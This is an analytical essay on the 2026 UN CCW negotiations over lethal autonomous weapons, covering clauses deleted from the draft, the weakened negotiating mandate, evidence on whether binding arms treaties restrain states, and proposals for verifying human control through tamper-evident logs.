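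For commanders, the most important deletion is the ban on using a LAWS if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. A crew that sent a munition over farmland without knowing whether there were weather radars in the area might well have breached it. Oh reports that the United States called the clause a duplicate of the general rule that LAWS must comply with the law. Israel objected that IHL requires reasonable efforts to estimate the harm from the available information, but does not make lawful use depend on foreseeing a weapon's effects.

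These objections cannot both be right. If the clause repeats existing law, as Austria also believed, deleting it removes a clear statement of that law but changes nobody's duties. If Israel is right, the clause would have been one of the few new rules in the text. Either way, anyone who wants to criticise a reckless launch now has to rely on the general ban on indiscriminate attacks.

The report also drops the draft's limits on how many engagements a weapon may carry out by itself and on how it may change its own mission. France said afterwards that experts should revisit the question of mission changes.

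Other deletions affect engineers and manufacturers. The December draft applied its rules to design and development as well as use. It also called on states not to make, stockpile or transfer LAWS that cannot comply with IHL, apart from a few for training and countermeasures. These provisions matter because a commander can't correct design mistakes in the field, such as the lack of a way to recall a munition. A government could also now sell an unlawful weapon to a less careful buyer without violating the text.

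Legal reviews partly fill this gap because they start while a weapon is still in development. The September report changes the draft's "should" to "must" for these reviews, although Türkiye insisted that each state would conduct them only according to its own obligations. But the report omits the draft's clause on reviewing modified weapons, which matters most for software that engineers keep retraining. The United States said the group needed more time to work out when and how to review modifications.

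### Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

Human Rights Watch lists these four requirements among the deletions. The December draft also omitted them, but in den Bosch restored them in June 2026. The September report omits them again.

Russia, India and Israel complained on 2 September that terms such as "traceability" were unclear. The next day, according to Oh, a speaker from the University of Nottingham defined a system as predictable if people can reliably expect its behaviour in foreseeable conditions, and explainable if they can understand that behaviour. The speaker defined traceability as recording and keeping a system's inputs, outputs and actions so that someone can reconstruct them. Türkiye replied that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for systems that learn, and Pakistan answered that it was not asking for absolute predictability. As the ICRC described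 the draft in August, it required only that the weapon's functions be "adequately predictable and reliable".

Predictability and reliability help a commander decide whether to launch, while traceability helps investigators find out later what went wrong. Many armed forces will probably keep logs anyway, but investigators can no longer cite a UN text that calls for them.

### Ethics, human rights and the order of three words

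The phrase "due regard for ethical considerations" was so vague that deleting it may change little in practice. But it was one of the few parts of the draft that could support an argument from human dignity. People who think machines must not kill even lawful targets cannot rely on the rules of IHL, which permit killing those targets.

Human Rights Watch also objects that the report narrows the scope from all international law to IHL, leaving out human rights law. In den Bosch described the requirement slightly differently, as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". The change matters less than it might because the CCW deals with armed conflict, so its rules probably would not have covered an autonomous gun on a peacetime border anyway.

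One of the sharpest disputes was over how to describe the human role. "Human judgement and control" became "control and human judgement", so "human" no longer clearly described the control. Portugal and Pakistan wanted to keep the original order because the new wording might let a machine exercise control by itself. Pakistan had distinguished the two terms in 2025 much as Britain did, treating control as the power to act on a judgement by starting, changing or stopping the attack. A munition that shuts itself down after an hour is under some control, but it may not be under a person's control at the time.

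Governments that wanted the old phrase are already interpreting the new one to mean the same thing. Italy and Türkiye both accepted the paragraph, but a week after the adoption Italy described the report as recognising "human judgment and control", exercised directly or indirectly. Türkiye had already stated for the record that the wording creates no new standard.

### How the cuts happened

Many of the changes came at the very end. In den Bosch circulated a revised draft on 3 September, according to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. On the afternoon of 4 September he proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets talks finish after a deadline, and moved the talks to another room. Human Rights Watch reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

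Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, summarised a *Washington Post* investigation based on documents and accounts from three people familiar with the talks, who described a closed session with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and the changes came too fast for small delegations to keep up. Xinhua has a motive to emphasise American misconduct, but NV, a Ukrainian outlet with no such motive, relayed the same investigation in *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). Austria also publicly complained about "fundamental changes" that a few delegations had made at the last minute.

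The *Post*'s list of deletions includes a requirement that people review AI-identified military targets before a strike. The December draft had required only that a human assess the legal obligations. The newspaper also found that some of the deleted wording resembled the Pentagon's 2023 directive. In June, President Trump had ordered a revision of that directive within 90 days. US lawyers may therefore have wanted to avoid endorsing in Geneva what the Pentagon was about to change, although nobody has shown that this was the reason.

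### The ICRC's two additions

In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross asked the UN Group of Governmental Experts to keep the existing draft as a baseline and proposed two additional rules, but the group adopted neither rule.

One proposal would prohibit the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons systems that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents a person. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing, because a sensor would have to recognise civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

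The other is the limit to objects that are military by nature, such as warships. The December draft's version was looser, asking states to restrict the weapons to "military objects". Many things that are not military by nature can become lawful targets through their use, purpose or location, such as a bridge that an army is about to cross.

Excluding bridges would limit armed forces very little. A bridge doesn't move, so a person can select it and send an ordinary missile. The limit matters more for vehicles. An insurgent group that carries its fighters in civilian pickup trucks would be safe from weapons that search for their own targets, while a regular army with tanks would not. Governments that mostly fight insurgents therefore have a reason to object, but the insurgents' use of civilian pickups also supports the rule, because a sensor can't easily tell a fighter's pickup from a farmer's.

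Of the weapons discussed earlier, the ship's gun would pass both tests when it fires at missiles. The mine that explodes under any truck would pass the first test but fail the second. The munition that attacks only military radars would pass both and could still kill a family living next to a radar, so limits on place and time would still be needed alongside the two rules.

### Five days in November

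The GGE recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse its elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The conference met in Geneva from 16 November. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two timetables that were already on offer. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee, proposed 15 negotiating days in each of two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted 25 days and a draft protocol in 2027.

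Magnus Løvold, whose newsletter favours a treaty, followed the text hour by hour. His account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) shows how it shrank:

| When | What the draft mandate proposed |
|---|---|
| 23 October | To negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
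| Friday afternoon | To negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | To "negotiate" an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | To "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The GGE will meet in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the outcome more accurately than Thöni did.

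The November mandate's failure to specify a convention matters more than the loss of the word "negotiate", which supporters of a treaty took as a defeat. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result five years later was a treaty. The November mandate refers only to an "instrument", so supporters will have to win the argument about its legal form in 2028, under the same voting rule.

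### What governments want, and why

Russia said in September that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, that lethal autonomous weapons systems have big advantages, and that the Group of Governmental Experts should remain a forum for discussion. At the Review Conference, it blocked the agenda on the first day. On the last night, it reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not instructed them to accept negotiations of any kind.

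The United States prefers voluntary norms, but it asked for more work than Russia did. It proposed a multi-year mandate with more meetings, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply IHL to these weapons. The proposal fits the US view that existing law is sufficient and only needs explaining. It would also postpone any decision on a treaty while the technology, in which the United States leads, continues to develop.

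China said the least. It welcomed the report, supported the "continuous development of rules" and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. None of this commits China to anything, and it could be agreeable as long as Russia and the United States were doing the blocking. India wanted the group to continue deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technologies.

European governments disagree. Austria, Belgium and Ireland belong to the group of seven. Austria argued that another mandate for discussion would solve nothing and that, without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept a combination of binding and political commitments. France said it could support negotiations, but also that it would work towards any mandate that could win consensus. Britain spoke of "preserving the momentum" and did not mention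 a treaty. Larger military powers may be more cautious partly because they have more weapons to lose and partly because they doubt that a treaty without the United States and Russia would protect them.

Panama, another of the seven, suggested that the parties cut the meetings to five days a year if the new mandate only repeated the old one, because small delegations have other work.

### How consensus shaped the result

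According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported moving to negotiations by September, and 70 of them were CCW parties. Support had grown from the 42 states that Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records in a joint statement a year earlier. The 70 parties made up 55 per cent of the CCW's 128, which would have been enough to start negotiations by majority vote, but the CCW works by consensus, so they needed the other 58 not to object.

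The rule also gives governments that want no new rules a stronger bargaining position, because they get what they want if talks collapse. Governments that want a treaty would lose their forum and perhaps three years of work, so they have a reason to accept almost any text at 3:30 in the morning, and their opponents have a reason to wait until then. Each concession in November was sensible on its own, because the alternative was no agreement, but together the concessions removed what the majority had come for.

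The advantage of consensus is that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have all accepted the September characterisation, including the capability test, which covers many of their own weapons. A treaty among willing states could define LAWS much better, but those five could ignore it. If one of them claims in 2028 that its searching munitions are not LAWS, other states can quote a text that it approved.

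However, the agreement does not commit these states to do anything about the weapons it describes. The rule will apply at least twice more, when the GGE finishes the instrument and when the parties choose its legal form.

### The General Assembly votes

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, and support there for negotiations looks overwhelming. In its 2025 resolution 80/57, the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee went further and called on the parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. Løvold reports that Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.

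These votes are weaker evidence of support for a treaty than they appear to be. "An instrument" could mean voluntary guidelines, so a government can vote yes without wanting to be bound. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a lower figure from the middle of the Review Conference, and Jurist describes even those 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to one. At least 65 of the states that voted yes are therefore not on the campaign's list. The number of yes votes has also hardly changed since 2023, when 164 states voted for the first such resolution in committee. The main change is that the United States voted yes then and no longer does.

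Assembly resolutions of this kind also can't instruct the CCW to do anything. Three weeks after the vote, two of the five states that had opposed the resolution got most of what they wanted in Geneva.

### A treaty outside the CCW

Supporters have ways around the veto. The General Assembly could convene negotiations and let states adopt the text by vote. A group of governments could also write a treaty on their own and invite others to join, as states have done with other weapons.

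The remaining option is to use Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties have the UN convene a conference on a new protocol. That takes 65 states, and 70 already support negotiations. In September, Panama suggested exploring this option and mentioned a working paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore that raises it. But Article 8 also provides for states to adopt new protocols in the same way as the original convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents would surely insist on consensus again, so even if a majority secured a conference, it might not produce a protocol.

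If negotiators could outvote Russia and the United States, they could restore the clauses the GGE deleted and add the ICRC's two rules. They could also cover policing and the software behind target lists, which the CCW talks mostly leave out.

The obvious drawback of a treaty is that the states with the most advanced weapons would probably not join. A promise by Austria never to send munitions that search for targets over a town would protect very few people, because few are at risk from Austrian munitions. A treaty might still influence states that never join it, and the best evidence on that is the history of earlier weapons bans. NATO members would face a further problem because their forces fight alongside American ones. A Belgian officer in a joint headquarters might have to refuse to help plan an attack that American colleagues consider lawful.

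A separate process would also start with fewer supporters than the vote totals suggest. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks elsewhere, saying that splitting them could deepen divisions. South Korea and India made similar points. Two sets of rules might define the weapons differently, so that the same drone counted as a LAWS under one but not the other.

Løvold thinks serious states should leave now. Others could reasonably give the CCW until 2028, since the mandate still allows a binding protocol and nobody would have a separate treaty ready much sooner. While they wait, supporters of a binding agreement could draft their own text as a fallback and a source of pressure. Russia calls the CCW the best possible platform and discussion anywhere else "counterproductive", so it seems to value keeping the subject there. In November it gave up very little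 to keep it there, and its opponents had no other negotiation ready to join.

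## Do binding arms-control treaties restrain states more than voluntary commitments?

By 2028 the CCW's parties have to choose between a binding protocol on autonomous weapons and a non-binding framework. Supporters of a protocol assume that states keep treaties more reliably than voluntary commitments, which history only partly supports. States began breaking a treaty on submarine warfare on the day Britain entered the Second World War. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union started withdrawing thousands of nuclear weapons without a signed agreement.

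### What legal force adds

A state joins a treaty by formally consenting to it, often after a vote in parliament. It usually has to give notice and wait before leaving, so a new minister can't drop the commitment quietly.

Treaties also change domestic law. When Britain joined the ban on anti-personnel mines, it passed the Landmines Act 1998, under which anyone who makes or uses such a mine faces up to 14 years in prison. An engineer at a British arms company therefore has a personal reason to refuse to work on one. Prosecutors cannot charge anyone simply for breaching a political declaration.

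If a state breaks a treaty, the other parties can demand that it stop and make amends. Some treaties also provide for inspectors. Armies rarely let foreigners into their bases unless a legal text specifies where they may go and what they may copy.

No police force enforces treaties, and most arms treaties have no inspectors either. *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* notes, in discussing the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, that negotiations take time and can fail. A treaty can also be so loosely worded that no state has to change what it does.

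### Submarines

In 1936 the main naval powers signed a protocol in London that restated rules from a 1930 treaty. The rules barred a submarine from sinking a merchant ship before putting the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted. By 1939 nearly 50 states had accepted the rules, including Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States.

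On 3 September 1939, hours after Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than 100 people. The captain had apparently mistaken it for an armed ship and disobeyed his orders. Over the following months, Germany gradually loosened those orders, while Britain armed its merchant ships. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

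The rules failed mainly because following them removed most of a submarine's value. A submarine survives by hiding, but to comply it had to surface next to a ship that had a radio and might have a gun. It also had no room for the people it was supposed to save. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the protocol, but it did not base his sentence on those violations because the British and Americans had fought in much the same way.

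### Blinding lasers

The CCW's 1995 protocol forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. It doesn't forbid making them, and it allows lasers that guide bombs, measure distances or dazzle people temporarily. More than 100 states have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. The protocol has no inspection system, yet there is no well-documented case since 1995 of an army using such a weapon in war.

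Armies gave up very little by accepting the protocol banning blinding lasers, because rifles could already stop enemy soldiers and generals did not want their own troops blinded. The danger was real, since a Chinese company was offering a blinding laser for sale in 1995, but the weapon might have remained rare without the protocol.

The words "specifically designed" also leave a loophole, since a government can call a blinding laser a dazzler. The CCW's experts avoided this in their September 2026 report on autonomous weapons by describing what a system can do rather than what its makers intended.

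### Chemical weapons

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention is the strongest case for binding law. It bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons, and 193 states belong to it. Each state declares its stocks and its weapons plants, along with civilian factories that handle certain dangerous chemicals above set quantities. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit the sites to check the declarations and watch the weapons being destroyed. A member state can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another state, though none has done so.

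By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons stocks that its members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The US Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stock in 1985, eight years before states signed the convention, so the treaty was not responsible for all of this. But without the treaty's inspectors, other governments would have had only the owners' word that the weapons were gone.

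Inspection worked much less well against a government determined to cheat. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and had used chlorine in other attacks. The other parties suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a mild penalty. Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, which Russia denies. The OPCW confirmed which chemical was used but did not identify the attacker.

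The convention got rid of large stocks that governments were willing to give up and made small secret ones harder to deny, and a voluntary declaration could hardly have done either.

### Anti-personnel mines

In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed to restrict mines but not to ban them. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate a ban outside the CCW, and 122 signed the Mine Ban Treaty 14 months later. Its members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, though they can ask for more time to clear it. The treaty relies on annual reports rather than routine inspections.

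According to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), which campaigners for the ban publish, 94 parties to the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Twelve states outside the treaty have not ruled out producing mines, but only four of them seem to be doing so. Landmine Monitor (2025) also counts 31 parties that have finished clearing their territory. Few of these mines would have been destroyed or cleared so quickly without a deadline, though some parties have missed theirs. Greece, for example, was due to destroy its stock by 2008 but still has mines.

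The treaty may also have influenced the United States, which never joined. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), the United States made no new anti-personnel mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. This is some of the best evidence that a ban can affect countries outside it. But the United States also rarely needed such mines in the wars it fought in those years, and in December 2025 Pete Hegseth lifted the geographic limits on their use with a single memo.

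The Mine Ban Treaty's hardest test came after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) reports that five of Russia's neighbours gave notice that they were leaving: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each exit took effect six months later. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again. The remaining parties expressed "regret" but could do little more.

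Ukraine couldn't follow them, because the treaty doesn't let a state leave while it is at war. It announced instead that it was suspending the treaty, and the other parties replied that the treaty doesn't allow suspension either. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Landmine Monitor has nevertheless found Ukraine using anti-personnel mines. The rule against wartime exits therefore made Ukraine's mine use unlawful but didn't prevent it.

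These departures show that a treaty will not restrain a state that comes to believe it needs the weapon to survive. But the five states stayed for more than three years after the invasion, whereas a government that had only endorsed a declaration could have started laying mines in the spring of 2022. The five left openly, gave the required notice, and make up only 3 per cent of the membership. With Lebanon's accession, 162 states are still bound.

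Casualties are a poor measure of whether the ban works. Mines and leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years. But the largest numbers were in Myanmar, which never joined the ban, and in Syria, where families were returning to homes surrounded by old munitions. Clearance teams destroyed about 115,000 anti-personnel mines that same year, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) by MAG, a mine-clearance charity.

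### Cluster munitions

According to MAG, the mine ban inspired a similar treaty on cluster munitions in 2008. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many of the bombs don't explode until a farmer or a child finds them. More than 110 states belong to the treaty. By the end of 2023, they had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 1.5 million munitions containing nearly 180 million small bombs.

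Most of the states likely to use cluster munitions stayed out of the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Russia and Ukraine have both fired them in their current war, and from 2023 the United States supplied Ukraine with more. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the convention.

Two provisions of the Convention on Cluster Munitions matter for autonomous weapons. One lets a member's troops serve alongside allies who use cluster munitions, provided they don't use the weapons themselves. A treaty on autonomous weapons could include a similar provision for cases such as a Belgian officer serving in a joint headquarters with Americans. The other exempts munitions with fewer than ten small bombs if each bomb weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. Germany has artillery shells of this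 kind that search the ground for armoured vehicles. The negotiators thus treated a weapon's ability to find its own target as a way of protecting civilians. An inspector could check most of the exemption's criteria by weighing the bombs and examining their technical drawings.

### Two commitments without a treaty

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its land-based short-range nuclear weapons and remove those on its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. By mid-1992, the United States had taken the weapons off its ships. A treaty would have taken years, and Bush feared that a collapsing Soviet Union would lose track of its warheads.

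Each side wanted the other's weapons under control and had little use for many of its own, so neither needed a binding treaty to act. But the United States says that Russia never finished what it promised, Russia disagrees, and without inspections neither can prove its case. Neither side had to give notice before changing course, and the United States is now developing a new nuclear cruise missile for its submarines.

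More than 80 states, including the United States, endorsed a declaration in Dublin in November 2022 on bombing and shelling in towns. They promised to restrict or refrain from using explosive weapons there, "as appropriate", when they expect civilian harm. Russia and Israel did not endorse it, so the destruction of Ukrainian cities and of Gaza is weak evidence of whether the declaration works.

The American campaign in Iran is a better test of the voluntary declaration, and the result isn't encouraging. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the Pentagon had nearly abolished Central Command's civilian-harm team before the strike on the school in Minab. A government that took the declaration seriously would probably have kept the team. The other states that endorsed the declaration had no procedure for objecting to the cuts.

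### What studies of many treaties find

Seven cases can't settle the question, because anyone can choose cases that suit an argument. In a 2022 review, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues pooled 224 quantitative studies of treaties between more than two countries. To put the results on a common scale, they converted each one to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty. A Z-statistic shows how clearly an effect differs from zero but not how large the effect is.

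*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on human rights, humanitarian matters, security, the environment and the sea had no measurable effect overall. Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no clear difference.

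Trade is a favourable case for treaty compliance because a country that raises its tariffs can expect others to raise theirs. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts such reciprocal exchanges with disarmament, where all states have an interest in each state's compliance and independent inspection matters more.

The review is weaker evidence against arms control than its title suggests. "No measurable effect" can mean that a treaty failed or that nobody has studied it well. The review also leaves out two-country treaties, which include most nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. It did not compare treaties with voluntary texts, but it found that effects were larger when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing rather than from its ratification or entry into force. This favours voluntary texts, because it suggests that the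 public promise may have more effect than the legal duty.

Voluntary texts have had disappointing results too. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* examined a voluntary code on hiring health workers from abroad. Researchers interviewed informed people in four rich countries 11 months after the code was adopted and again after four years. Both times, most said the code had led to no significant policy change. This evidence comes from health care, but defence ministries have at least as many reasons to ignore voluntary guidance.

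The political scientist James Morrow studied compliance with the laws of war using a dataset that rates how each state in the twentieth century's interstate wars treated each of its enemies on nine issues. *Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo, 2006) describes the dataset, and *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow, 2009) reports 947 ratings based on evidence. Compliance was full in 41 per cent of these, high in 32 per cent and low in 21 per cent, with outright noncompliance in 6 per cent.

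In a simple comparison, ratifying a treaty made almost no difference to compliance. After controlling for the issue, the type of government and the enemy's conduct, Morrow found that democracies complied more with treaties they had ratified, while ratification changed little for other governments. Morrow had already reported this in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007). When both enemies had ratified, each was more likely to answer violations with violations. This reciprocity was 28 to 162 per cent stronger than in the other cases, and it deterred some violations, though not many.

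Democracies that had not ratified the relevant treaty behaved worst. About a third of this effect comes from bombing. Democracies have bombed on a very large scale, and no treaty on bombing has ever entered into force. Morrow concludes that the pattern doesn't fit the idea that states comply out of moral restraint.

Chilton's review, *Gaming the Laws of War*, illustrates reciprocity with Germany's treatment of prisoners in the Second World War. About 4 per cent of prisoners from the Western powers died in German camps, compared with 57 per cent of those from the Soviet Union, which had not ratified the treaty on prisoners. However, the example is weakened by the Nazis' view of Slavs as subhuman, since they would probably have starved Soviet prisoners even if the Soviet Union had ratified the treaty.

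### Do treaties change states or only sort them?

States tend to join treaties that they already mean to keep. Suppose 50 of 150 states use a certain weapon. A ban attracts 95 of the states that don't use it and 15 that do, and ten of those 15 then stop. Five of the treaty's 110 members now use the weapon, or under 5 per cent, compared with 35 of the 40 states outside it, or about 88 per cent. This gap of 83 percentage points overstates the treaty's effect, because 15 of the members, or 14 per cent, would have used the weapon without it. The ban therefore reduced use among members by only nine points.

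George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the related argument in 1996 that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little that states would not have done anyway. The laser protocol fits this description. In 2005 Jana von Stein re-examined a well-known study of a monetary agreement, and most of the apparent effect of joining disappeared once she accounted for selection.

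Morrow partly accepts the point. In Chilton's summary of Morrow's theory, the laws of war reveal what states want rather than change it. This information is still useful, because an army that expects its enemy to spare prisoners has a reason to do the same. The theory also implies that pressing reluctant governments to join can backfire, because other states could no longer infer a government's intentions from its signature.

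Better evidence comes from states that gave up weapons they had, such as those that destroyed the 55 million mines. Norway is weaker evidence because it has never had a serious use for cluster munitions against its neighbours. On this evidence, binding treaties do restrain some states, mostly by setting deadlines, changing domestic law and making withdrawal slow and public. The effect is moderate, and it is weakest in a war for survival.

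### Why arms control is rare

Arms-control treaties may help, but states sign few of them, and the usual explanation is fear of cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors in, but enough access to prove that a base contains no banned weapons may also be enough to show an enemy how to attack it.

Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the condition for a deal that relies on spies and satellites alone is:

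[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a failed effort in time. S is what the two sides save by having a deal, which is also the most a cheater can lose. G is how much better off the cheater is if armed than if punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected penalty for cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

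With invented values of S = 10, G = 40 and k = 2, the other side needs a 50 per cent chance of detection when the chance of quick success is 20 per cent. If the chance of success rises to 25 per cent, it needs a 73 per cent chance of detection, and at 30 per cent it has to detect every attempt.

When spies and satellites cannot verify compliance well enough, a state has to admit inspectors, but they must not learn so much that the other side would prefer to attack. If verification requires more openness than is safe, no deal is possible. Between the world wars, states managed to limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors even when it had little left to hide, because it thought the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman examine three such arms races, which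 account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries.

### Which precedents fit autonomous weapons?

The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people resembles the bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. It covers a class of weapon that many people find repellent, and soldiers can understand the rule without legal advice. But armies would give up more than they did with lasers, because an autonomous gun guarding a border saves considerable manpower.

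A general duty of human control is much closer to the submarine rules. It governs how armed forces use a weapon they are allowed to own, and it may hinder them most when they need the weapon most. Submarines had to surface to comply. A drone that needs approval for each target has to keep its radio link, and an enemy who can jam the link can defeat the drone. If a treaty required such approval everywhere, states would probably abandon it early in a serious war. They would be more likely to keep following a rule that required only a well-informed human judgement before launch, with limits on area and time, because the weapon would keep more of its military value.

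Morrow also ranked eight of the nine issues by average compliance, which was best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians. Soldiers can't use nerve gas unless their commanders issue it, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a villager. When individuals can break a rule on their own, the enemy can't tell whether a violation is a crime or a policy, and retaliation spreads. The ranking suggests that negotiators could expect poor compliance with a rule on human control if any drone operator can switch off the need for approval, and better compliance if only a headquarters can do so, with a code it issues for a particular mission.

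Reciprocity is less promising because it was strongest where both enemies had ratified the same treaty, and a stand-alone treaty would probably not include the United States or Russia. A CCW protocol that both countries accepted might therefore provide more restraint in a war between large powers, even with weaker rules, provided the rules were clear enough for each side to recognise a violation.

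### Can anyone verify human control?

Limits on autonomy are harder to verify than limits on missile numbers, because two drones that look identical may differ only in one software setting. An army could show inspectors software that waits for human approval and replace it later the same day. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, cheating is quick and detection is poor. Inspection also creates a serious security risk, because anyone who reads the targeting code learns how to build decoys that fool it. For similar reasons, Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons.

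Investigating after an attack is not much easier. Investigators can find traces of sarin in soil and blood, but they can't tell from a crater whether a person approved the strike. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which it said were programmed to attack without a data link. It is still not publicly known whether any of those drones selected a target by itself.

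One proposal is to make weapons keep tamper-evident logs. The system records each target it proposes and each time a person approves, changes or cancels an attack. With each record, it also computes a short string of characters, called a fingerprint, from that record and the previous fingerprint. If someone later alters a record, every fingerprint after it changes. The army sends the latest fingerprint to an outside body each day. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the attacks, but anyone who asks to see that day's records can use it to tell if the army has altered them.

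Inspectors could check a random sample of strike records instead of all of them. Suppose an army logged 5,000 strikes, and in 5 per cent of them nobody had given the required approval. A random sample of 60 records would contain at least one of these about 95 per cent of the time. The army would have to commit to the contents of the whole log before it knew which 60 records the inspectors would choose. Inspectors bound to secrecy could read those records months later, when most of them had lost their military value, so the security risk would be fairly small.

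A log proves only that nobody changed it afterwards. An army could run some of its drones without logs, or have a program press the approval button. Inspectors could catch some of the unlogged use by counting munitions. If a state bought 1,000, has 700 left and lost none in accidents, it should be able to produce launch records for the other 300. A program pressing the button is harder to catch, although presses exactly four seconds apart would look suspicious. Even when an officer takes ten seconds to press the button, the log can't show whether the officer was thinking about the decision.

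A loitering munition also destroys its onboard memory when it explodes, so its records must be stored on the ground or be sent by radio before the attack. If the radio link fails before then, the log will lack the period that inspectors most want to know about.

Negotiators could avoid some of these problems by limiting hardware. A munition whose battery lasts ten minutes can't search for an hour, however it is programmed, and an inspector can test the battery without learning anything about the target profile. A weapon whose only sensor detects radar emissions can't find people by their body heat. Such limits are crude and would rule out some harmless uses, but a state couldn't remove them overnight with a software update.

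Even without a treaty, logs help an army find its own mistakes. They are not yet a reason to expect a government that wants to cheat to comply, and Poirier and Hoffman's results suggest that transparency achieves little when rule-breakers face no consequences. A treaty could impose consequences, such as banning violators from buying parts from other members. States that only endorse a declaration could keep the same logs, but they would have no duty to show them to anyone.

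### Four legal forms compared

The table compares the forms that rules on human control could take. Its entries for a protocol and a stand-alone treaty are based on existing protocols and treaties, but negotiators could choose different terms. A CCW protocol would have the best chance of including the large military powers, while a stand-alone treaty could have much stronger rules.

| | UNESCO recommendation | Military declaration | CCW protocol | Stand-alone treaty |
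|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | To submit it to national authorities and report; none to follow its advice | None in law | Legal duties, in wording that no CCW party blocked | Legal duties, as strict as its members want |
| Membership | All UNESCO members | Whoever endorses it, recently 28 to 61 states | CCW parties that consent, at most 128 today | Willing states, probably without the United States and Russia |
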